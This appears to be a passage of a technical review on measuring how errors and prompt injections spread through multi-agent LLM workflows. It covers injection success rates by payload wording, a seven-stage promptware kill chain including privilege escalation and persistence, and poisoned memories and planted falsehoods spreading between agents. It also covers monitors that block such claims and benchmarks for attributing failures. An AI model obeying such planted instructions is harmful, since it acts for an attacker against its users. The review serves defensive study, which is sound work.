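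A pass rate also depends on the payloads used, so a test with a single wording may be measuring the effect of that wording. When the injection was in the first result, GPT-4o-mini followed a plainly worded payload in 5 of 20 runs and one that assigned it a new role in 15 of 20. Rashidi calls the differences between wordings statistically insignificant, but compared each wording only with the original. Comparing 5 and 15 directly with Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 0.4% that chance alone would produce so large a gap.

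Success rates by channel also leave out how many attacks reached each stage. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) reports attacks on a system of six agents, with success rates of 43% through tool outputs, 31% through messages between agents and 28% through the coordinating agent. These are the highest rates among three older models, and they don't show at which stage the failed attempts stopped. The 31% also doesn't measure how often a poisoned document would have produced a hostile message.

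Counting only exposed runs can leave very few cases at the later stages. Pulipaka and colleagues avoid this by planting the false memories directly when they test retrieval and use. Otherwise, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have had just 15 cases in the set about later actions. Planted memories may differ from those an assistant would have written, so the study also reports rates for the whole chain. The paper is also an example of how easily writers can lose track of a denominator. Its abstract gives 60% to 89% as the share of retrieved memories that led to the attacker's intended action, while its introduction gives the same range as the share of memories that were retrieved.

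### Seven stages in real and demonstrated attacks

Test workflows contain only the boundaries that their designers thought of. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists more, based on 36 incidents and studies between February 2023 and January 2026. "Promptware" is the paper's term for planted prompts that work like malware. Adding up the columns of its incident table gives the following counts.

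| Stage | What happens | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted text enters the model's context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something its training or instructions should prevent | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The planted text makes the model look for available tools and data | 1 |
| Persistence | The text remains available for later use | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker can send the agent new instructions | 2 |
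| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or programs | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker achieves the aim, such as stealing data | 36 |

Three attacks involved two stages, 11 involved three, 13 involved four and nine involved five. None involved more. In total, 22 attacks involved at least four stages, but the abstract gives the number as at least 21 and the introduction as at least 15. The figure of 15 matches the count for attacks from 2025 and January 2026 alone.

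All 36 attacks reached the last stage, so the number of stages doesn't measure how far an attack got. A two-stage attack skipped the middle stages and still achieved its aim. The list can't provide pass rates either, because it leaves out failed attempts and many of its entries are researchers' demonstrations rather than crimes. None of the three attacks from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with 15 of the 21 in the latest period. The increase may be because assistants gained memory and connections to other programs, or because researchers looked for more elaborate attacks.

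The list is more useful for deciding what to log. Wang's four stages correspond roughly to initial access, persistence, lateral movement and actions on objective. Searching for a canary won't reveal privilege escalation, because the same string can accompany a permitted or forbidden action, so testers also have to record which actions the agent was allowed to take. Persistence requires a longer test, in which testers can keep the memory store after each run, start new sessions with ordinary tasks, and search those sessions for the canary.

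## Measuring how an error spreads from agent to agent

Pass rates work well when a corrupted input moves through stages in a fixed order, but in many systems agents read, check and build on one another's messages. Suppose the company adds a reviewing agent, C, to the invoice workflow and puts all three agents in a shared discussion. Agent A posts the false account number, B uses it in a draft, and C asks whether it is right. A checks its own summary and confirms the number. Two messages now support the number, but both rely on the same line in the PDF. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) warns that repeated endorsement can turn one agent's error into a false consensus.

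The discussion can also help, because C might check the supplier register and correct the others. To predict the outcome, an analyst needs to know who reads whom, how readily agents adopt an error, and how readily they drop it.

### An epidemic model of a group of agents

Some researchers borrow their mathematics from the study of infectious disease. A model published in 2026 has three parts:

- **The communication graph, A**, is a grid of ones and zeros. There is a 1 wherever one agent reads another's messages.
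- **The transmission rate, β**, is the chance that an agent adopts the error in one round after reading a message from one agent that holds it.
- **The correction rate, δ**, is the chance that an agent holding the error drops it in one round.

Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i holds the error. In the usual form of such models, each round changes it as follows:

new sᵢ = (1 − δ) · sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) · [1 − Π(1 − β · sⱼ)]

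The first term covers an agent that held the error and did not drop it. The second covers an agent that did not hold the error but adopted it from at least one of the agents j that it reads. If β is 0.3 and an agent without the error reads two agents that hold it, the probability that it adopts the error is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51.

While the error is still rare, the graph's effect on its spread depends only on the spectral radius ρ(A), which can be calculated by hand for small graphs. Every agent starts with the number 1, and in each round its new number is the sum of the current numbers of the agents it reads. The spectral radius is the average factor by which the numbers grow per round in the long run.

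- If three agents all read one another, the numbers go from 1, 1, 1 to 2, 2, 2 to 4, 4, 4. They double every round, so ρ(A) = 2.
- If the three form a chain in which neighbors read each other, the numbers go from 1, 1, 1 to 1, 2, 1 to 2, 2, 2. They double every two rounds, so ρ(A) = √2, or about 1.41.

Each round multiplies a small outbreak by about 1 − δ + βρ(A), so the error grows at first if βρ(A) is greater than δ. With β = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, the fully connected group has βρ(A) = 0.6, and the outbreak grows by 10% per round. The chain has βρ(A) = 0.42, and the outbreak shrinks by about 8% per round. The two groups differ only in that the fully connected group also links the agents at the ends of the chain.

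### Which falsehoods spread, and from where

The researchers who proposed this model tested how falsehoods spread in six common agent frameworks, using groups of three or four agents. In the first test, they planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in one agent's standing instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the falsehood by the end of every run, even though some groups included a reviewer. Standing instructions carry unusual authority, so this test shows how a group treats an error that one agent has fully accepted, not how easily a false document would convince that agent in the first place.

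In frameworks where a coordinator passes work to the other agents, a falsehood spread much further when it started with the coordinator. In LangGraph, a falsehood planted in the coordinator reached the whole group, while one planted in a worker led to an average infection rate of 9.7%. The figures for CrewAI were 100% and 15.9%. The coordinator's errors go straight to all the workers, but a worker's error has to get past the coordinator first.

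In a second test, the falsehood arrived as an ordinary message, and the researchers counted how often it ended up in the finished work. A bare false claim succeeded in at most 12% of runs for every combination of framework and task except one, where the rate was 47%. When presented as company policy or as an urgent security fix, the same kind of claim succeeded in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in CrewAI. CrewAI and LangGraph both use a central coordinator, so the shape of the graph can't explain the gap between them. How the software selects and passes on messages probably matters too.

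### Late corrections

The same experiments are weaker evidence that late corrections fail. The researchers intervened at step 2, 4 or 6 and measured the false material accumulated by then, which was 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds' worth respectively. That amount rises almost automatically over time and doesn't show how often the correction worked.

*The Hallucination Snowball*, by Singh and Pawar, provides more direct evidence. They planted 346 errors in a workflow where four agents work in sequence to produce a financial analysis. GPT-4o detected 72% of the errors after the first agent but only 51% after the fourth. A false figure became part of a calculation, then part of a sentence, and finally part of an approved conclusion. A checker who sees only the conclusion cannot compare the original figure with its source.

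### Detection must be able to stop the message

The paper that presents the epidemic model also describes a defense that sits between the agents. It splits each message into separate claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts the record, the software blocks the message and returns it to the sender to rewrite, along with the conflicting evidence, a process called rollback. If the sender keeps repeating the claim, the software removes it to keep it from the other agents. Claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts go to a further check or move on with a warning label, depending on the setting.

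In its strictest setting, this defense kept the falsehood out of the final work in 94% of runs and produced usable, uncorrupted work in 93%. When each agent only reviewed its own messages before sending them, both figures were 32%. Another monitor replaced entire suspicious messages with a placeholder. It kept the falsehood out in 79% of runs, but only 11% ended with usable work, because the placeholders also removed information the other agents needed.

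The researchers then left the screening on but turned off rollback and isolation. The falsehood stayed out of the final work in only 3% of runs, compared with 2% with no defense, and the agents and screening together used almost five times as much text. **Detection alone did not contain the spread**, because the next agent still received the claim. This is nearly true by definition, but it matters for any company whose monitoring only logs warnings.

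The 94% may be optimistic for other workplaces, since the defense was able to check claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves. The supplier register could do the same for account numbers in the invoice workflow, but a claim about what was agreed in a meeting may have no such reference.

### Whether an epidemic model fits a handful of agents

The growth condition describes an error that hardly any agent holds yet, but in a group of three, a single agent with the error is already a third of the group. In the fully connected example, if one agent is certain to hold the error at the start, the full equation gives an expected 1.1 agents with the error after one round, 0.95 after two, and eventually about 0.44. The expected number falls by more than half even though the growth condition holds.

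The condition also fails for workflows where messages only move forward. In the original invoice workflow, B reads A but A never reads B. The hand calculation goes from 1, 1 to 0, 1 to 0, 0, so the spectral radius is zero and the condition can never predict growth. But an error can still pass through every agent once. In the first test, the planted notice reached an average of 89% of agents in a one-way chain built with LangChain. Stage-by-stage pass rates describe this kind of workflow better.

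To test their model, the researchers followed a random codeword through groups of five agents for five rounds, with 20 trials for each type of graph. They started the model from the average adoption in the first round, then chose β and δ to match the averages in the other four. The match was close, but a model with two adjustable parameters can fit many four-point curves. Even when they fitted the model to the attack runs, its predictions for those same runs were typically off by 17 percentage points.

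The condition also separated safe groups from unsafe ones poorly. With the strict defense in place, only 4% of the LangGraph group and 8% of the AutoGen group held the falsehood at the end, but the fitted values still satisfied the condition for growth. At 7% growth per round, a falsehood spreads little in a few rounds. The researchers call their indicator a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

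Larger groups don't have a sharp threshold either. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, simulated 32 agents using a similar model, in which an error should grow if a ratio R is above 1. In one series, the error reached at least seven agents in 4.6% of runs when R was 0.64 and in 19.6% when R was 1.20. The risk rose gradually, so a team can't assume it is safe at R = 0.9. Niu and colleagues also show that extra links help an error spread if every link is assumed to carry the same influence, but don't change the threshold if each sender is assumed to divide a fixed amount of influence among its readers.

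### One rate can hide different agents

Niu and colleagues also ran a test with six copies of grok-4.3. Each copy had a private source with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%, and saw a false claim from a colleague that the prompt described as 80% reliable. On average, a third of the agents that saw the claim adopted it, whether each agent had two, four or five neighbors.

The one-in-three rate was an average across agents that responded differently. The agents with sources rated 74% and 78% always adopted the claim, the one with a source rated 80% answered that it was unsure, and the other three always kept their own answer. When all six agents were connected, the first false claim produced 1.67 new adopters on average. The spread stopped there because no other agent would adopt the claim, whereas an epidemic model with a single rate would predict further growth. Niu and colleagues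 acknowledge that the experiment tested instruction-following and doesn't measure how readily agents believe false claims in ordinary work.

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a misleading passage to one of three debating agents. Depending on the model and task, this agent disagreed with a given peer in 50% to 93% of cases, compared with 7% to 39% for an agent that had not read the passage. When it disagreed, however, the others were no more likely to adopt its answer than that of a dissenting agent that had not read the passage. The misinformed agent had more influence because it disagreed more often, and its influence also depended on when it spoke.

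When one agent was misinformed, debate was no better than a majority vote among three agents that never communicated. When two or all three were misinformed, debate was better by up to 24 percentage points, though not for every model and task. Debate can therefore spread an error or repair one, depending on how many agents start with it. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accounts for this by estimating separate effects for messages from correct and incorrect senders.

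### REPA measures each agent's response

REPA, a method that Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, developed, gives each agent its own estimates instead of using a single rate for the group. It works as follows:

1. Run the same task twice, once normally and once with a planted error.
2. Have a language model compare the two versions of each agent's input and output. This observer scores the difference from 0 to 1 for each of four kinds of error: false facts, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to the source, and irrelevance.
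3. Use many such pairs to estimate how changes in earlier messages affect each agent's input, and how changes in its input affect its output.
4. For a new task, measure the change where the error enters, then carry it through the estimates in the order in which the agents ran. Where two paths meet, add their effects.

Suppose there is only one kind of error, and the planted line changes agent A's input by 0.5. If A's output changes 0.8 times as much as its input, A's summary changes by 0.4. If B's input changes half as much as the summary, it changes by 0.2, and if B's output changes 0.9 times as much as its input, B's draft changes by 0.18. If B also reads the PDF, and this adds 0.15 to the change in its input, the draft changes by (0.2 + 0.15) × 0.9 = 0.315.

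When an agent speaks several times, REPA treats each turn as a separate step. This converts a loop into a longer one-way sequence, so the method needs no growth condition and works for a short discussion.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six types of workflow, using questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They compared it with a direct estimate, which predicts the change in the final answer from the change at the source and ignores the agents in between. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the method ranked the test conditions by vulnerability in the correct order.

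| Measure | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, REPA | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Rank correlation, direct estimate | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Average error, REPA | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Average error, direct estimate | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

REPA was much better at ranking the conditions but only slightly better at predicting the size of the change. An average error of 0.23 is large on a scale from 0 to 1. Across ten subject areas, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and the average error from 0.02 to 0.49. REPA can therefore help a team choose which of two workflows to protect first, but it can't supply probabilities for a fault tree. Its scores also measure changes in text, and a large change doesn't always make the final answer wrong.

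The observer's scores in the prediction tests may be biased because its input included information about the planted error, along with an instruction to ignore it. If so, the correlations may be too high, though the comparison between methods is probably less affected because all of them used the same scores. Yu and colleagues later checked how well the observer agreed with two stronger models, but they used a different scoring procedure, so the check doesn't validate the earlier results.

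REPA also assumes that effects are roughly proportional, which describes a majority vote poorly. When three agents vote, a false answer changes the result only if a second agent gives the same one. The method has so far been tested only on Qwen models and fixed workflows, so it may not work for agents that choose their own workflow.

The same experiments showed that an error can do harm without spreading if every agent reads it at the start. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when a false fact was in material that all the agents shared, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. Shared documents therefore belong among the common causes in a fault tree.

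REPA can also work backward to find a faulty agent. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent so that it returned only a placeholder, REPA identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that used only local changes. A missing answer is easier to notice than a plausible false account number, so the success rate may be lower for ordinary errors.

### Errors that shrink along a chain

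*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler measures for agents that revise an answer one after another. Each version gets a hallucination score from 0 to 1, based on how well reference facts and a judging model support its claims. Relative propagation is the change in this score from one agent to the next, divided by the earlier score. The amplification factor is the last score divided by the first, so a value below 1 means the error shrank.

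In 250 chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, an amplification factor of 0.64. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims between agents and classified 35% as corrected, 21% as preserved errors, 7% as errors that got worse, and 15% as claims that an agent had deleted or wrongly "corrected". Some of the improvement in the score therefore came from removing content, including true content.

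The order of the models may explain part of the decline. The published averages for each model match the averages for each position, which suggests that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main test and LLaMA-3-70B always wrote third. In a separate test that varied the order, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it wrote last, compared with 0.42 when it wrote first in the main test, so seeing earlier answers does seem to help. LLaMA scored even lower when it wrote last, at about 0.27. Jamshidi and colleagues also propose an equation for how much of an error carries over from one agent to the next, but leave estimating its coefficients to future work, so the equation can't yet predict what would happen in longer chains.

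These results don't contradict the nearly complete spread in the epidemic tests, because the errors were different. Jamshidi and colleagues asked about subjects such as photosynthesis and DNA, where a later model can often correct a mistake using what it learned in training. Training data doesn't show whether a company has moved its data or which bank account a supplier uses, so adding more agents to the invoice discussion won't help unless at least one checks the register.

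## Finding the decisive step by reading the trace

When a run fails without a planted error, someone has to work backward through the trace from the bad result to the step that caused it. This task, called failure attribution, means naming the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for it, Who&When. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling its 184 failed runs, or 27 minutes per run, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels. That effort is the main reason to have a language model read the traces instead.

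### Two definitions, two culprits

Who&When defines the decisive step as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. To test a step, the annotator imagines replacing its action with a correct one, keeping everything before it and letting the later steps adapt, then judges whether the run would have succeeded.

Chen and colleagues define the decisive step differently in TraceElephant, the benchmark they built from their 220 failed runs. They define it as the earliest step at which every feasible continuation leads to failure. A run still counts as recoverable while an agent responsible for catching the mistake has yet to act.

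Suppose a supplier's PDF is a poor scan, and agent A makes up two digits of the account number. Agent C's job is to check each draft against the supplier register and correct any errors.

1. Agent A opens the PDF.
2. A writes a summary that contains the made-up digits.
3. Agent B reads the summary.
4. B drafts a payment to the wrong account.
5. C approves the draft without opening the register.
6. The payment rule passes the draft to the bank.

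Correcting either step 2 or step 5 would have saved the payment. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive step is the earlier one, agent A's step 2. Under the TraceElephant definition, it is agent C's step 5, where failure becomes inevitable. After step 4, the run could still succeed because C could correct the draft. A developer needs the first answer to reduce invented numbers and the second to find out why the review failed.

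The TraceElephant label resembles the point of no return, but the two can fall at different steps. If C skips the register nearly every time, the run has almost no chance of success after step 2, but the label stays at step 5 because it depends on what C is supposed to do. Both definitions also rely on events that never happened. The annotators imagined the corrections, and only restarting the runs could test whether they were right.

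### Five ways to read a trace

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three methods, mainly with GPT-4o. In all-at-once reading, they gave the model the whole log in one prompt. In step-by-step reading, they added one step at a time until the model identified a mistake. In binary search, the model picked the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake, then received only that half, and repeated this until one step remained.

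The table shows results for 58 runs of Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes, and their number largely determines the price.

| Method | Tokens | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 17,106 | 57.0% | 4.4% |
| Binary search | 34,659 | 44.0% | 6.9% |
| Step by step | 87,720 | 36.0% | 7.9% |
| All at once, then step by step | 149,177 | 57.0% | 12.3% |

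In the combined method, the model first reads everything to choose an agent, then examines only that agent's steps. These figures average tests with and without the correct answer to the agents' task. The best result for a single method was 8.77%, from reading step by step without the correct answer. That is five correct steps in 57 runs (Wilson interval 4% to 19%). Random guessing would score 4.2%, so the first methods may have been little better than chance on these runs.

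A fourth way is to let an agent query the trace. Chen and colleagues gave a model tools to list the outputs of all steps, open the input and output of one step, and submit an answer. Given the full trace and the correct answer to the task, this agent found the decisive step in 30.3% of cases, compared with 28.1% for reading all at once, 16.7% for reading step by step, and 12.9% for binary search. Step-by-step reading did better than reading all at once in Who&When. Chen and colleagues suggest that it did worse here because their traces have more steps, which makes the later prompts too long for the model to use well.

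The fifth way is to re-execute part of the run. Chen and colleagues took up to three suspected steps from the querying agent and replayed the run to each one. They then changed the request to steer the model away from the mistake and watched the next three steps. This raised step accuracy to 33.3%, or about seven more runs out of 220. Because they did not continue to the end of the task, the test shows whether the agent's behavior improves over those three steps, not whether failure was already inevitable. Re-execution also needs a working copy of the environment, which in the invoice workflow would have to include a simulated bank.

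Querying can be expensive too. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes Sauron, an agent that investigates a trace over several sessions. In a test on real agent errors with GPT-5.6 Sol, it cost two to three times as much as methods that read the trace in one or two calls, but its location accuracy was 18 percentage points higher. With a cheaper model, Sauron still did better than those methods, at about half their cost.

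### Labels made by rerunning

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, replaced human annotators with reruns. For each failed run, a model that knows the correct answer proposes a small correction at the first step, and the software reruns everything after it. If the run still fails, the model tries the next step. The decisive step is the first one whose correction makes the run succeed. They also corrupted single steps in successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labeled runs, which they used to train a small model to find decisive steps.

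Reruns test the Who&When definition directly, but the published procedure reruns each step only once. Suppose an agent would succeed in 20% of reruns even without a useful correction. The chance of at least one lucky success in the first five steps is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and the procedure would then label a step that did not matter as decisive. Rerunning each step several times would reduce this problem but require proportionally more compute.

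### Better scores on the same runs

By October 2026, the best published step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs had risen to 32.8%. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, reached it with a method called EMFA, which works as follows:

1. Find the step where the failure becomes visible.
2. Build a graph of which steps used information from which earlier steps, and follow it backward.
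3. Go through the connected steps in order, marking where an error enters, changes, spreads or gets corrected.
4. Look separately for loops in which agents keep trying without making progress.
5. Choose up to four suspects, and ask a model which repair would have prevented the failure.

The last step is a prediction, since EMFA doesn't rerun anything. On the other 126 runs in Who&When, which come from automatically assembled teams and have at most ten steps, EMFA scored 50.0%. When Liao and colleagues removed the search for loops, that score fell to 33.3%.

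EMFA's lead is less secure than its rank suggests. On the Magentic-One runs, it beat the next-best method by 3.45 percentage points, or two runs out of 58. Liao and colleagues also took some competitors' scores from earlier papers. EMFA has fixed rules for settling disputes, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a plan or the one that carried it out, and these rules may fit the way Who&When was labeled better than they fit other benchmarks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead of GPT-4o, EMFA's scores dropped to 24.6% and 40.5%.

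*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported 24.1% on the Magentic-One runs with GPT-5 and 53.2% on the shorter runs with DeepSeek-R1. The method also builds a dependency graph, but it is given the task's correct answer, which it uses to generate a hypothetical corrected run. It then searches around the leading candidate for a step whose correction would help more. The full method took about 300 seconds and used 32,000 tokens, compared with 15 seconds and 6,000 tokens for reading the whole trace at once. Most of the benefit came before the local search. Without that search, the method took 32 seconds and averaged 30.1%, compared with 32.7% for the full version.

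Older methods also do better with newer models. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran five of them on all 184 Who&When runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and got step accuracies of 30.4% to 36.4%. EMFA's two scores with the same model combine to about 35%, so its advantage over older methods may largely disappear when they all use this model. But the two studies used different settings, so only a direct comparison could settle this.

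### Long runs are harder

LongRCA Bench contains 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. It defines a run's decisive step as the earliest step that introduces an error that contributes to the failure and is never repaired. In the example with the made-up digits, that is step 2. If an instruction already contains the error, the instruction gets the label rather than the agent that follows it. Half of the runs continue for at least 48 steps after the decisive one.

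The same five methods scored 2.8% to 13.2% on these runs, compared with 30.4% to 36.4% on Who&When with the same model and scoring rules. The tasks differ as well as the lengths, so length may not explain the whole drop.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues developed RCTA, a method for long logs. It summarizes the log in segments, uses the summaries to choose suspicious steps, and retrieves the original text of those steps. It then adds the instructions that the agents involved had received, so the model can judge whether an agent introduced the error or inherited it. RCTA scored 24.1% on the long runs and 41.8% on Who&When. Stronger models helped only a little. On a subset of 200 long runs, RCTA scored 27.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3. *CoLFA* (2026) also uses the handoffs between agents to decide which steps the model should compare.

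**People often disagree about the decisive step too.** When two annotators independently labeled the same LongRCA run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Experts then settled the disagreements and removed 60 runs with unclear or poorly supported labels. These figures make an exact score of 24% look less poor, but they also suggest that many long runs have no obviously decisive step.

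For TraceElephant, the annotators' agreement on the decisive step was 0.64 (not 64%) on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Chen and colleagues say they divided the runs among three annotators but don't state how many runs had more than one annotator, so it is hard to tell how much evidence the figure is based on.

### The first mistake is a different target

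*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asks models to find the first mistake. The paper counts a step as a mistake if the agent commits to a decision that is wrong given the evidence it has at the time and that leads away from a solution. The agent may still recover, so the first mistake is not necessarily decisive.

Rahman and colleagues' benchmark, Traverse, includes 306 failed software-engineering runs and 541 failed command-line runs. Of six large models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software engineering, finding the exact decisive step in 26.8% of failed runs, and GPT-5.5 did best on the command line, with 32.3%. The models were often close. When Rahman and colleagues accepted answers within three steps, GPT-5.5 rose from 21.9% to 48.7% on software engineering. But in about 43% of the failed runs they studied, they found no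 single turning point because the failure built up gradually. Asking for one decisive step in those runs would force an arbitrary answer.

Rahman and colleagues also trained Scout, a four-billion-parameter model, on their step labels. They report that it locates first mistakes better than the much larger models. In a separate test, Scout chose among several attempts at the same task, which raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified. These gains are good evidence that Scout can recognize a successful attempt, but only indirect evidence that it can find where a failed one went wrong.

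### Which scores are comparable

| Test | Step to find | Correct answer supplied? | Best exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, Magentic-One runs, 2025 | Earliest correction that would save the run | No | 8.8% |
| Same runs, EMFA | Same | No | 32.8% |
| Same runs, DCFA | Same, or the most helpful correction if none is enough | Yes | 24.1% |
| TraceElephant, reading only | Failure becomes inevitable | Yes | 30.3% |
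| TraceElephant, with re-execution | Same | Yes | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench, RCTA | Earliest unrepaired error | No | 24.1% |
| Traverse, software engineering | First mistake | No | 26.8% |
| Traverse, command line | First mistake | No | 32.3% |

The rise from 8.8% to 32.8% is a fair measure of progress because both tests gave GPT-4o the same runs and withheld the correct answer. The two TraceElephant scores can also be compared with each other. Only DCFA received the answer, so its score is not comparable with EMFA's. TraceElephant's 30.3% should not be ranked above LongRCA's 24.1% because the runs, definitions and information supplied all differ.

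Even the meaning of "step" varies. CoLFA counts a tool's output as part of the step that called the tool, while *RecordRoute* (2026) allows several agents' records to share a step number. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes the target as the step where failure becomes unrecoverable, but applies this description to benchmarks whose labels follow other definitions. It leaves out the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark, because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". That benchmark's errors are planted and its runs average only 7.5 steps, so high scores there don't show that a method can find natural errors in long runs.

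Accuracy at naming the agent at fault also needs a baseline. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a method can name the right agent but the wrong step, because one agent may act many times. RCTA named the right agent role in 51.1% of the long runs, while always naming the role most often at fault for each type of task would have scored 40.3%. All of these scores also rest on the assumption that the fault lies in an agent's step, although some failures start in the software around the model.

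At these levels of accuracy, attribution can help a developer decide which steps to read first, but it can't settle who was at fault in a single run. Totals over many runs are more reliable. Zhang, Yin and colleagues found that all three of their methods identified the agent that caused the most failures in Magentic-One, even though they got most individual steps wrong. Totals can still be biased, however. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, accuracy was 52% when the decisive step came in the last third of the run but only 8% when it came in the first third. A count based on these predictions could therefore miss many of the early errors that cause failures much later.

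### What to log

Recording what each agent received makes failure attribution much more accurate. When Chen and colleagues hid the inputs from their querying agent, step accuracy fell from 30% to 19%. When they also hid the description of the agents, tools and system design, it fell to 17%. Their headline improvement of 76% is the relative gain from 17% to 30%. Agent accuracy fell less, from 66% to 54%. They also judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, which records only outputs.

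A useful log for the invoice workflow would contain:

- the exact input to every model call, including instructions and any context the software added
- the model's output, with the arguments, result and status of each tool call
- every handoff in its original wording, with the sender and recipient, including entries in shared memory
- a permanent number for each step
- the versions of the prompts, tools and code in use

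The evidence for logging handoffs is weaker than the evidence for logging inputs. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues removed the handoff records from RCTA, its accuracy on the 200-run subset fell from 28.0% to 24.5% under that test's settings, a difference that could be due to chance. Handoffs are still worth logging because doing so adds little overhead.

Developers can collect inputs without rewriting their agents. Chen and colleagues used a small program that sat between the agents and the model, forwarded each request, and stored it with the reply. Complete inputs can contain bank details and private messages, so a company should restrict access to the log and remove sensitive material before sharing it.

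## Measuring how long an error stays hidden and how long it stays fixable

Identifying the decisive step shows where a run went wrong, but not how long the error could still have been fixed. If agent A makes up two digits of an account number, a person or another agent can still correct them if they notice before the payment settles. Zhao and colleagues measured how long errors stayed hidden and how long they stayed fixable in 1,184 failed runs of coding agents.

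### Three moments in a failed run

The runs come from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. An automatic test of the final result decides whether the agent passed. Zhao and colleagues combined seven models with three kinds of agent software and compared the 21 combinations on the same 89 tasks. In each failed run, annotators marked three steps:

- The decisive error is the error that determined the failure, judged with the whole run in view. The agent may have made other errors before it.
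- Lock-in is the step after which the annotators saw no successful correction.
- The first visible sign is the first output that reveals the problem, such as an error message. Some runs never produce one.

Two subtractions give the measures:

fix window = lock-in − decisive error

observability lag = first visible sign − lock-in

The lag is negative if the sign appears while the agent can still recover.

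One task asked an agent to find a code repository, move into its folder and build a website there. The run went as follows:

1. At step 2, the agent ran a command that should have moved it into the repository. The command printed nothing and left the agent outside. The agent took the silence for success, which was the decisive error.
2. At step 6, it started setting up the site in the wrong folder. It never went back to question where it was, so the annotators placed lock-in here.
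3. From step 7 to step 22, it wrote every page of the site without seeing an error message.
4. At step 23, it tried to add its work to the repository, and Git replied that there was no repository. This was the first visible sign.

The fix window was 6 − 2 = 4 steps, and the observability lag was 23 − 6 = 17 steps. Printing the current folder during the fix window would have exposed the mistake. The lag may be overstated, because the agent also ran two Git commands at step 6. Those commands normally produce an error outside a repository, but the published excerpt shows no output.

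The example also shows how much lock-in depends on hindsight. At step 10, the agent could still have found the repository and moved its pages there. The annotators put lock-in at step 6 only because the agent never did. Lock-in therefore describes what one agent did in one run. Estimating the agent's chances from that step would require restarting the run there.

Two annotators labeled each failed run, and their agreement on the three steps was at least 0.94 on weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is surprisingly high, given that annotators of LongRCA Bench chose the same step in only 40% of pairs. The runs here are shorter, and weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Both annotators also started from the same draft labels, written by Claude Opus 4.6, which probably made their answers more similar.

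### A median window of one step

The median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in at about step 12 and the median first visible sign at about step 16. Half of the failed runs lasted 27 steps or more. The median fix window was only one step, even though the median error and median lock-in were about five steps apart.

Both figures can be right because the median of one column may come from a different run than the median of another. Three invented runs reproduce the pattern:

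| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Fix window |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Second | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Third | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Median | 7 | 12 | 1 |

Averages don't have this problem. The average lock-in minus the average decisive error always equals the average window, here 11/3 steps.

The real windows varied just as widely. The published counts imply this distribution:

| Steps between decisive error and lock-in | Share of failed runs |
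|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| 1 or 2 | 17% |
| 3 to 10 | 24% |
| More than 10 | 20% |

In about two-fifths of the runs, nobody could have intervened between the error and lock-in. In another fifth, a reviewer who checked every tenth step would have looked in time to intervene. Zhao and colleagues also report that visible signs appear about ten steps after the decisive error, but that figure compares two medians, and the median for signs covers only runs that had one.

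The number of steps an agent takes doesn't measure how much time has passed. An agent can write a summary and draft a payment within seconds, whereas the bank may allow a day to cancel the payment.

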